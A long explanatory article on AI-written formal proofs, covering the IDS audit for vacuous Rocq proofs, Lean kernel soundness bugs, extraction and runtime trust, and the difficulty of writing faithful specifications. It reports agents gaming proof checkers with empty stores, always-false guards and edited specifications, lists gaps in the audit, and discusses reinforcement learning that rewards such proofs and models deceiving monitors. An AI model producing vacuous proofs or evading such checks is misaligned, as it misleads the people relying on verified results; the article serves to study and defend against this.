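IDS audits every finished file before returning it. The audit is an ordinary Python script, and no language model takes part in the verdict. It begins with three simple checks:

- The file contains no `Admitted`.
- Outside comments, it contains no `Axiom`, `Hypothesis` or `Parameter`.
- The project still compiles after the script has deleted all earlier build results, so an old compiled file can't stand in for source code that no longer works.

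The script then looks for four patterns of triviality, all of which Agarwal and colleagues had seen agents produce:

- a write operation that returns a fixed constant, which the specification accepts for every input
- a read guard that always returns true
- a refinement theorem about an empty set of cases, such as one with a relation that never holds
- an update that throws away the written value and returns the initial state

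An always-true read guard is a strange entry, because a causal store that answers every read immediately should fail the refinement proof. Agents presumably combined it with something else, such as discarding all writes. A store that keeps no writes can answer reads at any time without breaking causal order.

If a file fails any check, the coordinator passes it to the agent that learns from failed strategies, and the run continues.

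Agarwal and colleagues also ran IDS without the audit, counting a run as a success only if its result would have passed the audit. Seven of 21 runs succeeded, compared with 20 for the full system. Three of the seven successes were for read-your-writes, two for monotonic writes, one for the combination of these, and one for Chapar's specification. No runs succeeded for monotonic reads or the other two causal specifications.

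Some of the other 14 runs may have run out of time or money without any proof, rather than ending with an empty store. Agarwal and colleagues don't give the breakdown. But the difference between 7 and 20 is large and has an obvious explanation. Without the audit, a run ends with the first file that Rocq accepts, and on a hard specification an empty store takes far less work than a real one with more than a hundred lemmas. The agent needn't intend to deceive anyone to produce an empty store, since it is looking for a file that Rocq accepts.

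On VERINA's small Lean tasks, IDS solved 176 problems both with and without the audit. Most of these tasks' specifications determine the output for each input. A function that must return the largest element of a list can't meet its specification without returning a result, whereas a store can delay a request forever without returning a wrong answer.

The audit can't guarantee that a proof is useful, because its patterns come from tricks people have already noticed. Even the write guard that always returned false doesn't quite match any of the four descriptions, although the script may interpret them broadly. If the script rejected any guard defined as `false`, an agent could still write one that accepts a write only if the client's clock is less than 0. Clocks are natural numbers, so this guard would also refuse every write, without containing the word `false`. No script can recognise every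 such function, because whether a function always returns false is undecidable in general.

Some other gaps would be easy to close. The audit's list of forbidden words omits `Conjecture`, which Rocq accepts as another word for `Axiom`. `Print Assumptions` would be more reliable than counting words, since it finds assumptions regardless of which command or file introduced them. According to the agent's instructions, the audit also rejects changes to the specification, but the published list of checks doesn't include a comparison with the original. Adding this comparison would take one line of code, and it is important because an agent that can edit the specification can change it to fit any program.

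### When the kernel accepts a false theorem

The audit and the reviewer both rely on the kernel to reject invalid proofs. In July 2026, Lean's kernel failed to reject one. Ramana Kumar published an apparently complete Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which he had produced with AI help. The conjecture states that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody had found a counterexample, and Kumar's proof didn't contain one.

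De Moura (2026) explains what went wrong in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. Lean's users can define data types with parameters, such as "list of T", and can use one type inside the definition of another. For such nested types, the kernel generates an auxiliary type. If the data stored in the inner type never mentioned one of its parameters, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel never checked it. Someone could put a meaningless expression there and use it to prove `False`, the statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from `False`, including the negation of the Collatz conjecture. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

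People who don't want to rely on one kernel can export a Lean proof and check it with a separately written program. The main one at the time was nanoda, written in Rust, and a week-old version of it also accepted the false proof. That version did check the parameter that Lean's kernel had skipped, but an unrelated bug made it wrongly accept a certain kind of expression. Kumar's proof used an expression of that kind as the parameter. According to Lean's release notes (2026), the kernel bug could also defeat Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

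In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) takes this as a reason to doubt the value of independent checkers. He knows of no case in which one caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. Keeping a full proof for others to recheck also uses a lot of memory, and he compares it to towing a spare car that turns out to be broken too. He prefers a design that goes back to Robin Milner, in which the programming language allows only the rules of inference to create theorems, so nobody needs to store the proof.

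De Moura thinks the episode supports independent checking, because getting past both programs took two different bugs. He also cites a search by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used an AI specialised in security to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all the ones Selsam found. This result suggests that an attacker who knew about only one of these bugs would usually have failed. It doesn't refute Paulson, who meant errors that a second checker had detected in ordinary use.

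Both bugs in the July proof were ordinary programming mistakes, and language models have become good at finding those. Patrick Hulin had already used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find a different kernel bug, which Lean (2026) fixed six days before the Collatz one. The code around the kernel can fail too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of a bug in a function that cuts up strings.

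People have demonstrated this risk, but so far there seems to be little sign that agents exploit it on their own. The Collatz exploit depends on metaprogramming, in which a file runs its own code to build an ill-formed definition and passes it directly to the kernel. An ordinary proof doesn't need to do this. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to.

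Breitner responded by having the checker itself verified. As de Moura describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote a new kernel called con-leche under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also proved that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, which is an interpretation that makes all the accepted statements true. No interpretation makes `False` true, so con-leche can't accept a proof of `False` if it runs as written. It checks Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library of 2.5 million lines, in about 100 seconds.

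The condition "if it runs as written" depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, which turn con-leche into a working program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the Rust version follows the same algorithm. Lean's and Rust's compilers are unlikely to share a bug, so running both versions gives good protection against such bugs. The proof about con-leche still relies on the official kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that set theory is consistent. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, con-leche was one of the checkers that people used on it.

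IDS uses Rocq, so these kernels can't recheck its stores. Breitner mentions that the same wave of bug-hunting also found errors in other proof assistants. A 3,807-line proof is at least small enough to run through any existing second checker. De Moura warns that external checkers can't yet handle the largest planned Lean libraries, which would have more than a billion lines.

### From the theorem to the running program

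A proof in Rocq is about functions written in Rocq's language, and those functions can't send messages over a network. Running an IDS store therefore requires extracting the code to OCaml, compiling it, and using a separate runtime program to pass messages between the machines. The theorem doesn't cover the extraction, the compiler or the runtime. Agarwal and colleagues adapted their runtime from Chapar's, and to make it work with their version of OCaml they had to patch a bug in its network code that no proof about the store could have revealed.

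Extraction can also reintroduce a problem that the proof had ruled out. Natural numbers in Rocq have no upper limit, but Rocq's extraction to OCaml has an optional setting that represents them as machine integers, which are much faster. On a typical computer, these wrap around after 2⁶² − 1. Although Rocq had accepted a proof for all states, the counter from the start of this account, stored as a plain number, would then fail at one state, just as the 32-bit version did. At a billion increments a second, the counter would take almost 150 years to reach that state, so nobody would notice the failure, but a program that multiplies large numbers could exceed the limit almost immediately.

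The theorem about a store also depends on a model of the network, which the IDS specifications give as rules for how clients and replicas exchange messages. The runtime sends these messages over UDP, a protocol that can lose, duplicate or reorder packets. If the rules leave out one of these possibilities, the theorem doesn't cover the store's behavior when it occurs. People checking the specification therefore have to compare the rules with a real network, as well as check the definition of causal consistency.

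Which parts a user has to trust varies with the level at which the proof is done:

| Project | What the proof is about | What users must trust besides the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| IDS stores | Rocq functions | extraction, the OCaml compiler, the network runtime |
| Klaus and colleagues' cryptographic code | a Lean translation of Rust code | the tools that translate Rust into Lean, the Rust compiler |
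| The RISC-V interpreter | Rocq functions | extraction, the C++ compiler, the unverified input and output code |
| Lean-zip | Lean functions | Lean's compiler and its C++ runtime |
| Anthropic's 123 libraries | RISC-V instructions | the models of the processor and of Linux |

All of them also depend on the hardware. The last column can matter in practice, because one of the two bugs that fuzzing found in lean-zip was in Lean's runtime.

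A proof about machine instructions means that people no longer have to trust the compiler. Keles welcomes this but considers the remaining models of the processor and of Linux processes a lot to trust, and both need their own checks. He would like people to name the properties that have been proved about software instead of calling it "formally verified". An accurate description of the IDS store would be that, on a network that follows the modelled rules, everything clients can observe from these Rocq functions could also happen in the abstract causal store. This wording makes clear that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the store accepts any writes.

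Keles also explains why such precision used to matter less. Verifying the compiler CompCert or the operating-system kernel seL4 took experts so much work that nobody suspected them of proving something trivial. Reviewers examined the results and other researchers built on them, though both systems still turned out to have bugs. Proofs that an agent produces overnight lack this assurance, and there are far too many of them for the old kind of peer review.

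### Four questions about AI-written Lean

Mathematicians have run into the same problem. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45 per cent of them with some Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, sets out what to check before believing that such a theorem is correct. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reproduces its four questions:

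1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

A person has to check whether the statements match. The post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover this mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof would still succeed.

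A statement can also be correct but not the one readers expect. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code that the post discusses, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never presented the code as covering the main theorem, but someone who saw only that the paper came with checked Lean code would have wrongly concluded that the main theorem had been checked.

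Just reading the statement can be a large job. One AI-written proof covers the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The file with the theorem's statement imports more than 250,000 lines, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that determine what the theorem means. According to the post, nobody its author had met claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the theorem has a proof, because a wrong definition would probably have made it false. That argument works for a famous theorem with a long list of exact cases, but it would be a poor one for a store's specification, where a careless definition can easily make the theorem easier to prove. One person can at least read the 248 lines of the causal specification in an afternoon.

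Compiling a small project is routine, but Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the author's computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He made no claims about the work until Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He used a sandbox for the compilation because compiling Lean can run arbitrary code, including code that deletes files.

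A proof that the kernel accepts may still not prove the theorem as stated, because a Lean file can redefine its own notation. A line that looks like the theorem may mean something else by the time it reaches the kernel. Comparator deals with this by separating the statement from the proof. A person supplies a *challenge* file with the statement, and the AI supplies a *solution* file that has to prove it. The settings shown by Reservoir, Lean's package index, name both files, the theorems to compare and the axioms that the solution may use. IDS could do the same by checking every finished proof against a copy of the specification that the agent can't edit.

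Checking whether a proof passed only because of a kernel bug is now mostly automatic. Since version 4.35.0, Lean has had a single command that rechecks a project with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and its Rust translation.

People can use software to answer the last three questions with little effort beyond setting up the tools. They still have to answer the first themselves, because no kernel or audit can determine whether the 248 lines describe the store its users want.

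### Using the verdict to train a model

IDS uses a language model without training it further, so an empty store wastes only one run. But a developer can train a model on the checker's verdict. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A proof checker seems ideal for scoring because it is fast and consistent and needs no human graders.

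That kind of training reinforces vacuous proofs. Suppose a model finds a genuine proof in one attempt out of a thousand and a vacuous one in one attempt out of twenty. Of every 51 attempts that the checker accepts, 50 are vacuous. Training on those mainly teaches the model to write empty stores, which makes the next batch worse. Adding the IDS audit to the score would remove the four known patterns, but vacuous proofs that the audit misses would still earn a reward. A list of patterns that works well enough as a final check on a fixed model could therefore fail quickly as a training target.

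AlphaVerus, which Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck published in 2025, filters out such cases more actively. It has a model translate verified Dafny programs, including their specifications, into Verus, and keeps the successful translations as examples for later attempts, without changing the model's weights. The model could get a translation accepted by weakening the specification or assuming something false, and later translations could then imitate the bad example. AlphaVerus rejects known shortcuts by rule and has a model compare each translation with its original. It also has a model try to satisfy the translated specification with a trivial program. If that program passes, the specification is too weak and the translation is discarded.

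For the causal store, the developer would run this last test by asking an agent, before any training begins, for the laziest program that Rocq accepts, so the test doesn't depend on a list of tricks. One of the agent's first answers would probably be the store that refuses every write, and the developer could then add a requirement that rules it out. But the test misses any lazy program the agent doesn't find, and the model in training may become better at finding them than the agent.

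People who work with Lean disagree about how far such cheating could go. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a bet between Max, who works on formal methods and security, and Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean metaprograms. Max bets that within a year, an AI-written proof of some significant result will pass Comparator and occupy experienced Lean users for at least two days before they find that it is wrong. He argues that reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat, and that a model trained to get past both a checker and its human or AI monitors could become very good at deceiving people. Thomas also expects models to cheat, but thinks experts would catch them sooner, because a trick that gets past the kernel tends to look odd under any other kind of inspection. For example, the malformed definition in the Collatz proof causes an error when someone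 writes it as ordinary Lean code.

Thomas admits that his argument largely doesn't cover proofs whose statement is subtly wrong. For software, this is probably the more pressing case, because a model in training doesn't need to find a flaw in the kernel if it can earn the same reward with a guard that always returns false.

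## Where the formal specification comes from

Someone has to write those 248 lines before IDS can start on the causal store. If a Rocq file states no theorem, Rocq has no goal to display and no proof to reject, so the agent gets no feedback beyond type errors. The finished proof also shows only that the program satisfies the theorem, so the program can still be wrong if the theorem describes the wrong behaviour.

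### How a specification for sorting goes wrong

Suppose an agent must write a function to sort a list of whole numbers, and the specification requires only that the output be in ascending order. A function that always returns the empty list satisfies this, since it has no elements out of order. The table adds one condition at a time and shows a shortcut that still passes, with its output for the input [3, 1, 1, 2].

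| Condition added | A program that still passes | Its output |
|---|---|---|
| the output is in ascending order | always return the empty list | [] |
| it is as long as the input | return only zeros | [0, 0, 0, 0] |
| every element of the output occurs in the input | repeat the smallest element | [1, 1, 1, 1] |
| every element of the input occurs in the output | list each value once, then repeat the largest | [1, 2, 3, 3] |
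| each value occurs equally often in both | only a correct sort | [1, 1, 2, 3] |

The last condition requires the output to be a rearrangement of the input. Together with ascending order, it determines the result, so the conditions in between are unnecessary. But the two conditions can allow more than one result when a program sorts records. If it sorts customers by age, for example, two customers who are both 40 can appear in either order.

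Even the full specification puts no limit on time or memory. A function that tries every arrangement of the list until it finds one in ascending order could still be proved correct. Twenty elements have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so the search could take 77 years at a billion arrangements a second. IDS deals with speed through its benchmarks instead.

Experts overlook empty lists too. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, discusses GPT-4's specification for a function that returns the elements common to two arrays. It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays and ruled out duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it strong, but the empty list satisfies it for any two arrays. The corrected version requires an element to be in the result exactly when it is in both arrays.

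A specification can also be too strict, and it can be wrong about inputs as well as outputs. The precondition describes the inputs a program has to handle, and the postcondition describes the outputs it may return for them. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives four faulty specifications for a function that should return the leftmost position of a number in a sorted array, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is missing.

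- *Precondition too strict*: each element must be larger than the one before. This excludes the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, so the theorem doesn't cover it.
- *Precondition too lax*: the array may be unsorted. Binary search doesn't work on unsorted arrays, so nobody can prove it correct.
- *Postcondition too strict*: the result must be a position in the array. No program can satisfy this when the number is missing.
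- *Postcondition too lax*: any position where the number occurs will do. For the number 20 in the array above, the specification accepts position 3, though the leftmost is 1.

A precondition that is too lax or a postcondition that is too strict makes the theorem stronger than it should be, and people tend to notice because the proof fails. A precondition that is too strict or a postcondition that is too lax makes the theorem weaker, which is more dangerous because the proof succeeds and nothing draws attention to the mistake.

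In the extreme case, a precondition excludes every input. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which language models had to translate deliberately wrong arithmetic into Lean. One statement was that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model translating it declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean accepts a proof of the statement even though its conclusion is wrong.

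### What the IDS specifications leave out

For the IDS experiments, Agarwal and colleagues worked with their verification expert to write 1,018 lines of specification in five files, using the structure of the published Chapar specification. The hours and dollars they report for IDS cover only the work done after the specification was written.

The files describe how a store answers reads and accepts writes. They don't describe adding or removing machines while the store is running, changing its configuration, or recovering from faults. They also omit logging and monitoring, which a company running the store would need. Agarwal and colleagues see no reason IDS couldn't work from a richer specification, but they haven't tried one.

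Some omissions are harder to spot because they concern ordinary use. Suppose Ann and Bob each change the title of the same document before seeing the other's change. Neither write led to the other, so causal consistency doesn't determine their order. One replica may apply Ann's title last and another Bob's, and the replicas could show different titles forever. Agarwal and colleagues define the missing property, which they call convergence, separately from refinement. A customer who asked for "a store that keeps things in the right order" probably wouldn't ask about convergence, though someone who knows the theory of distributed systems would.

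### Interfaces written by experts

In the IDS experiments, an expert wrote the specification and an agent did the rest. *Rubrics, Templates, and Audits*, a guide to using agents with the verification language F*, recommends the same division of labour. It calls a specification used this way a *rubric*, by analogy with the marking guide a teacher writes before an exam.

A rubric in F* is often a typed interface, which lists functions and their types without the code. Besides specifying that a function takes and returns a list, an F* type can require that the result be in ascending order and contain the same elements as the input. An agent may then write any code that has the required type. According to the guide, expert-written interfaces of this kind let agents prepare a change of 253 commits affecting hundreds of files. The agents had the project's existing proofs as examples to follow,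 and people measured the speed of the resulting C code separately because the types didn't cover it.

The guide's smallest example is a lemma stating that reversing a list twice gives back the original. A function that returns its input unchanged also satisfies this lemma, so an agent that could edit the reverse function could make the proof trivial. To catch this, the guide suggests an audit that includes checking that the agent left the definitions unchanged and asking for a proof that the reverse of [1, 2, 3] is [3, 2, 1].

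Expert interfaces are the best-tested source of specifications because large verified systems have depended on them for decades. They require someone who knows both the application and a proof assistant's notation, and few people know both.

### Translating prose with a model

A model can instead write the specification from an ordinary description. Fang and Xiong did this for their RISC-V interpreter. One agent turned each instruction's entry in the manual into a plan. Two others wrote the code, theorems and proofs from the plan, without going back to the manual. A language model also wrote the tests. Nobody reviewed any of this during the run.

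A single misreading could therefore pass every check. The instruction JALR adds a 12-bit offset to an address, and the offset can be negative. Suppose the plan had treated offsets as never negative. The interpreter would then read the bits for −4 as 4,092, and from address 1,000 it would jump to 5,092 instead of 996. The theorem would require 5,092, so the proof would succeed, and a test based on the same misreading would pass too. Random inputs wouldn't reveal the mistake either if people only looked for crashes. There is no sign that this happened, but the checks that Fang and Xiong report couldn't have ruled it out. Comparing the interpreter with an existing RISC-V emulator would have been a good independent test.

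The system has one safeguard, which is to compare the theorem and the code with the original requirement after several failed proof attempts. But if the code and the theorem contain the same error, the proof succeeds and the system never makes this comparison.

An earlier idea was to compare several descriptions of the same program. Clover, published in 2023 by Sun, Sheng, Padon and Barrett, checks whether a Dafny program, its formal annotations and its English description agree with one another. Disagreement reliably indicates a problem, but the strength of agreement as evidence depends on whether the descriptions tend to share errors. If a model misreads one requirement in ten, it gets all three descriptions wrong one time in a thousand when its errors are independent, but one time in ten when it repeats the same misreading in all three. Clover's 62 test programs are no longer a challenge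 for writing code and proofs, since IDS solved them all.

Translating prose into a formal specification works best when the prose is already precise. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a Microsoft system that translates published standards for network formats into a small special-purpose language. A verified tool then generates the parser from that description, so there is no separate program to prove correct. 3DGen has produced parsers for 20 formats, including parts of the protocols behind web addresses and encrypted connections. Standards writers have usually spent years removing ambiguities that a customer's request would still contain.

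### Recovering a specification from a program

Agarwal and colleagues propose getting more specifications for IDS by having an agent read the code of an existing system and state the properties it guarantees. IDS would then look for a faster design with the same properties. The difficulty is that the code contains bugs as well as intended behaviour.

In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a program's bugs get into the specification a model writes for it. They collected 903 faulty C programs that people submitted to programming contests. They gave a model each program and the contest's task description, and asked for a formal specification without mentioning that the code was wrong. A good specification describes the task, so the faulty program should fail verification against it.

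With each of the three models, only about a quarter of the programs got a specification that fitted the task. Many of the other specifications contained syntax errors or were wrong in some other way, and verification usually failed. But 33 faulty programs passed with GPT-5.5, and 83 passed with GPT-5.4-mini. For all three models, more than half of the faulty programs that passed had a specification that described what the code did instead of what the task required.

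The problem was worst on the simplest programs, presumably because the verifier can complete a proof for those. Of the 72 faulty programs without branches, 29 passed with GPT-5.4-mini. Wang and colleagues had switched off the models' extended reasoning, so current models would probably do better with it on. They also judged the specifications mainly by running test cases, and couldn't classify 303 of GPT-5.5's.

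Wang and colleagues had the model work out the requirements before it saw the code, but this raised the number of faithful specifications over the three models only from 676 to 680. Adding rounds of repair based on the verifier's messages raised it to 799. With GPT-5.5, however, the later rounds made the results worse. A failed verification can mean that either the program or the specification is wrong, and the model sometimes changed a specification that had been right.

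Copying the code into the specification is tempting because it can make verification easier. In one example, a correct program counts the cells in a diamond that starts as one cell and gains all the neighbouring cells at each stage. The program returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 wrote that the result must equal 2n(n − 1) + 1, which does little more than restate the program, and the verifier accepted it at once. Given the task as well, GPT-5.5 defined the count stage by stage, starting at 1 and adding 4(n − 1) cells at stage n. This definition is much closer to the task, but proving that it matches the program's formula takes induction, which the automatic solver couldn't do.

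A language model can also rely too much on its training data. Tolmach and Klaus report that a research team asked Claude for a formal model of the consensus protocol in etcd, a widely used distributed store. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original paper on that protocol. It passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across a range of systems, leading language models wrote formal models with almost perfect syntax, but these matched the real code only about 46 per cent of the time.

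Tests are another source of specifications, as in the project that turned fuzz tests into theorems, though those theorems were mostly about crashes. Ordinary tests with expected outputs are more useful for checking a specification than for writing one. Lahiri recommends altering each expected output and seeing whether the specification rejects the altered version. For the input [3, 1, 1, 2], four of the five sets of conditions in the sorting table would wrongly accept the altered output [1, 2, 3, 3]. This check needs no program or proof, so it can happen before IDS starts, but it detects only the kinds of error that somebody thought to try.

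### Asking the user

Only the user can answer some questions about what a program should do, because the answers aren't in the prose, the code or the tests. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], while another may want [1, 3, 4], with both copies of the 2 removed.

TiCoder, one of several tools from Microsoft Research for turning intentions into specifications, asks the user about such cases without showing any logic. It generates several programs for the same request and looks for inputs for which their outputs differ. For "find the shared elements of two lists", it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeated elements. In a small study with 15 professional developers and short benchmark problems, the share of AI-written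 code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. The method can't find a misunderstanding that all the generated programs share.

Fang and Xiong's planning agent must also stop and ask whenever the requirement leaves open a detail such as the size of an integer or whether a comparison is signed. Agarwal and colleagues want to go further, with an agent that keeps asking what a person means until the specification is complete. For the causal store, it should ask what happens when Ann and Bob change the same title at once.

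### How well models write specifications

The small Lean tasks in VERINA include a test of specification writing, in which a model reads an English description and writes a precondition and a postcondition. According to *Beyond Type-checking* (2026), a postcondition passes if it accepts every correct output in a fixed set of examples and rejects every incorrect one.

In *Eliciting Specifications*, Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026) ran this test in October with and without questions to the user. In the version with questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned a simulated developer and rewrote the description. The model named in the table then had one attempt to translate the rewritten description into Lean.

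| Model writing the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 questions | Up to 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

The questions helped less than one might expect, considering that the model simulating the developer could see the correct specification. Even GPT-5.6's gain could just barely be due to chance, because with three questions it failed 12 tasks that it had solved with none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did worse with questions, mainly on postconditions. A longer description gives the model more to translate, and one wrong clause makes the result wrong.

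IDS solved 93 per cent of the same 189 tasks when it was given the specification and had to produce the code and proof. The comparison makes specification writing look harder than it is, because IDS could work on each task for a long time with Lean's feedback, while these models had one attempt. Some specifications also failed only because the test software couldn't decide whether they were right. However, none of the tasks resembles a replicated store, and *VERINA* (2025), the paper that introduced them, acknowledges that they are simple, standalone problems.

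Agents write better specifications when they can revise them. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues had agents write Verus specifications for 581 contest problems and let them try the specifications on sample cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8 per cent right, and the other leading models got between 51.1 and 57.8 per cent. The hidden test cases included inputs contestants had devised to break each other's programs, and these exposed faults that the official tests had missed. When a language model judged the specifications instead, it missed 26 per cent of the failures.

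Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much lower figure in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* They had models write Rocq specifications for 164 small Python functions. One function sorts only the elements at every third position, so its specification needs the rearrangement condition from the sorting example, plus a condition that everything else stays in place. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 28 per cent. But to pass, a specification needed a machine-checked proof that it accepted each of several hundred correct outputs. Only 30 per cent of Yang and colleagues' own carefully reviewed specifications passed that part of the test, so the 28 per cent score mostly measures how well the models could prove things in late 2025.

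In Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench*, the agent has to write Lean versions of 884 Python programs, with suitable theorems for each, and it isn't told which properties matter. Every file that Codex and Claude Code produced compiled, but their theorems covered only about 10 per cent of what the human-written references stated. The best coverage for any model was 15.6 per cent. A language model estimated the coverage, and its scores agreed only moderately with people's, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between 100 per cent compilation and 10 per cent coverage is too large for that to explain.

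Even the people who build such benchmarks can choose a weak theorem. One VeriBench program copies data into a buffer, or rejects the data if it is too long. The theorem meant to distinguish this program from an unsafe version is that if the copy succeeds, the data was no longer than the buffer. A function that rejects all data satisfies this theorem, just as a store that rejects every write satisfies causal consistency. A complete specification would also require the copy to succeed whenever the data fits.

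### Has the bottleneck moved?

Tolmach and Klaus, of the company Runtime Verification, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before proving anything about it, someone has to decide whether the theorem should be about memory errors, the order in which items leave the queue, or whether one slow part can block the others. They also have to choose assumptions, such as whether the computer can run out of memory and which operations can't be interrupted. A prover can't make these choices, because each leads to a different true theorem.

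Runtime Verification sells this kind of expertise, so it has an interest in the conclusion. Most of the measurements still support it, at least for small programs. Strong models can now prove correct nearly all the short programs in some benchmarks, but they write the wrong specification for a substantial share of similar programs.

For larger systems, proving may still be the bottleneck. In tests on multi-module Lean projects and in work on the CertiCoq compiler, agents left some proofs unfinished even though someone had already stated what to prove.

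There is also reason for optimism, because a specification is usually far shorter than the code and proof, and people can reuse it. Once an expert has written a 248-line specification of causal consistency, any number of teams can ask for stores that satisfy it, and each new reader may notice something the others missed. Many useful specifications are much shorter. For example, "Decompressing the compressed data gives back the original" fits on one line, and non-experts can understand it.

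An imperfect specification can also be useful. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection of Java projects. Tolmach and Klaus cite the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, who asked Opus 5.5 to formalise part of the company's software and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a few short prompts. A wrong model of the code does little harm when the goal is to find bugs, because a person or a test can confirm each one separately, but it matters when someone wants to conclude that no bugs remain.

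Keles is optimistic about verification in general but expects it to work better for some layers of software than for others. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can say precisely what an engine should do, but no formula defines whether a seat is comfortable and looks right. Engineers can still prove individual facts about a user interface, for example that the "delete" button always asks for confirmation, but these proofs don't show that the interface as a whole is good.

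Fedorin (2026) gives a more general reason in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*. Whether a specification suits its purpose usually depends on something outside the computer, so a better programming language can't settle it. Sorting is an exception because its purpose is entirely mathematical. Even requiring causal consistency rests on a judgement that people will be confused if they see comments on a photo but not the photo itself.

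### Specifications for AI systems that act in the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes formal guarantees for AI systems themselves, for which the dependence on the outside world becomes the central problem. The approach needs a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and other people can check the certificate. It may give a bound on the probability of harm instead of certainty.

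The verified stores already have this structure on a small scale. The rules for how messages travel are the world model, the abstract store is the specification, and Rocq is the verifier. But the world here is a computer network, where an engineer can list everything that might happen to a message.

The main objection is that nobody knows how to write such a list for a kitchen, or how to define harm. A robot that never moves comes close to satisfying the rule that a household robot must never injure anyone, so the specification must also require useful work. Someone also has to decide whether a bruise counts as an injury, or a missed dose after the robot tidies away its owner's pills. The world model would have to cover wet floors, running children and people's habits with their medicine. If it leaves out a child, that child can still get hurt even when the certificate is valid.

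Defenders of the approach can reply that engineers don't need to formalise all harm to prove something useful. For example, they could require the robot to stay below a certain speed whenever a person is within two metres. This requirement is precise, and a model of the robot's motors and brakes may be good enough to prove that the robot meets it, given reliable sensors. The theorem would be about speed and distance, so engineers would still need experiments and accident records to learn whether keeping to those limits prevents injuries, as with speed limits on roads.

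*Agents as Software* (2026) also has more limited aims. It proposes specifications for AI agents that interpret vague requests and act through other programs. It treats some unpredictability as unavoidable and tries to make the agents' behaviour easier to inspect and control. Because the agents act only through software interfaces, this approach avoids much of the difficulty with the physical world. For example, a rule that an office agent may not delete a file without confirmation is easy to state exactly, and ordinary code can enforce it.

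A rule against sending confidential information is harder to specify, because someone has to say what is confidential. The proposal allows specifications to contain conditions in ordinary language for such cases. If a language model decides whether a message meets the condition, a proof can establish that the agent never sends a message the model has marked as confidential, but not that the model marks the right messages.
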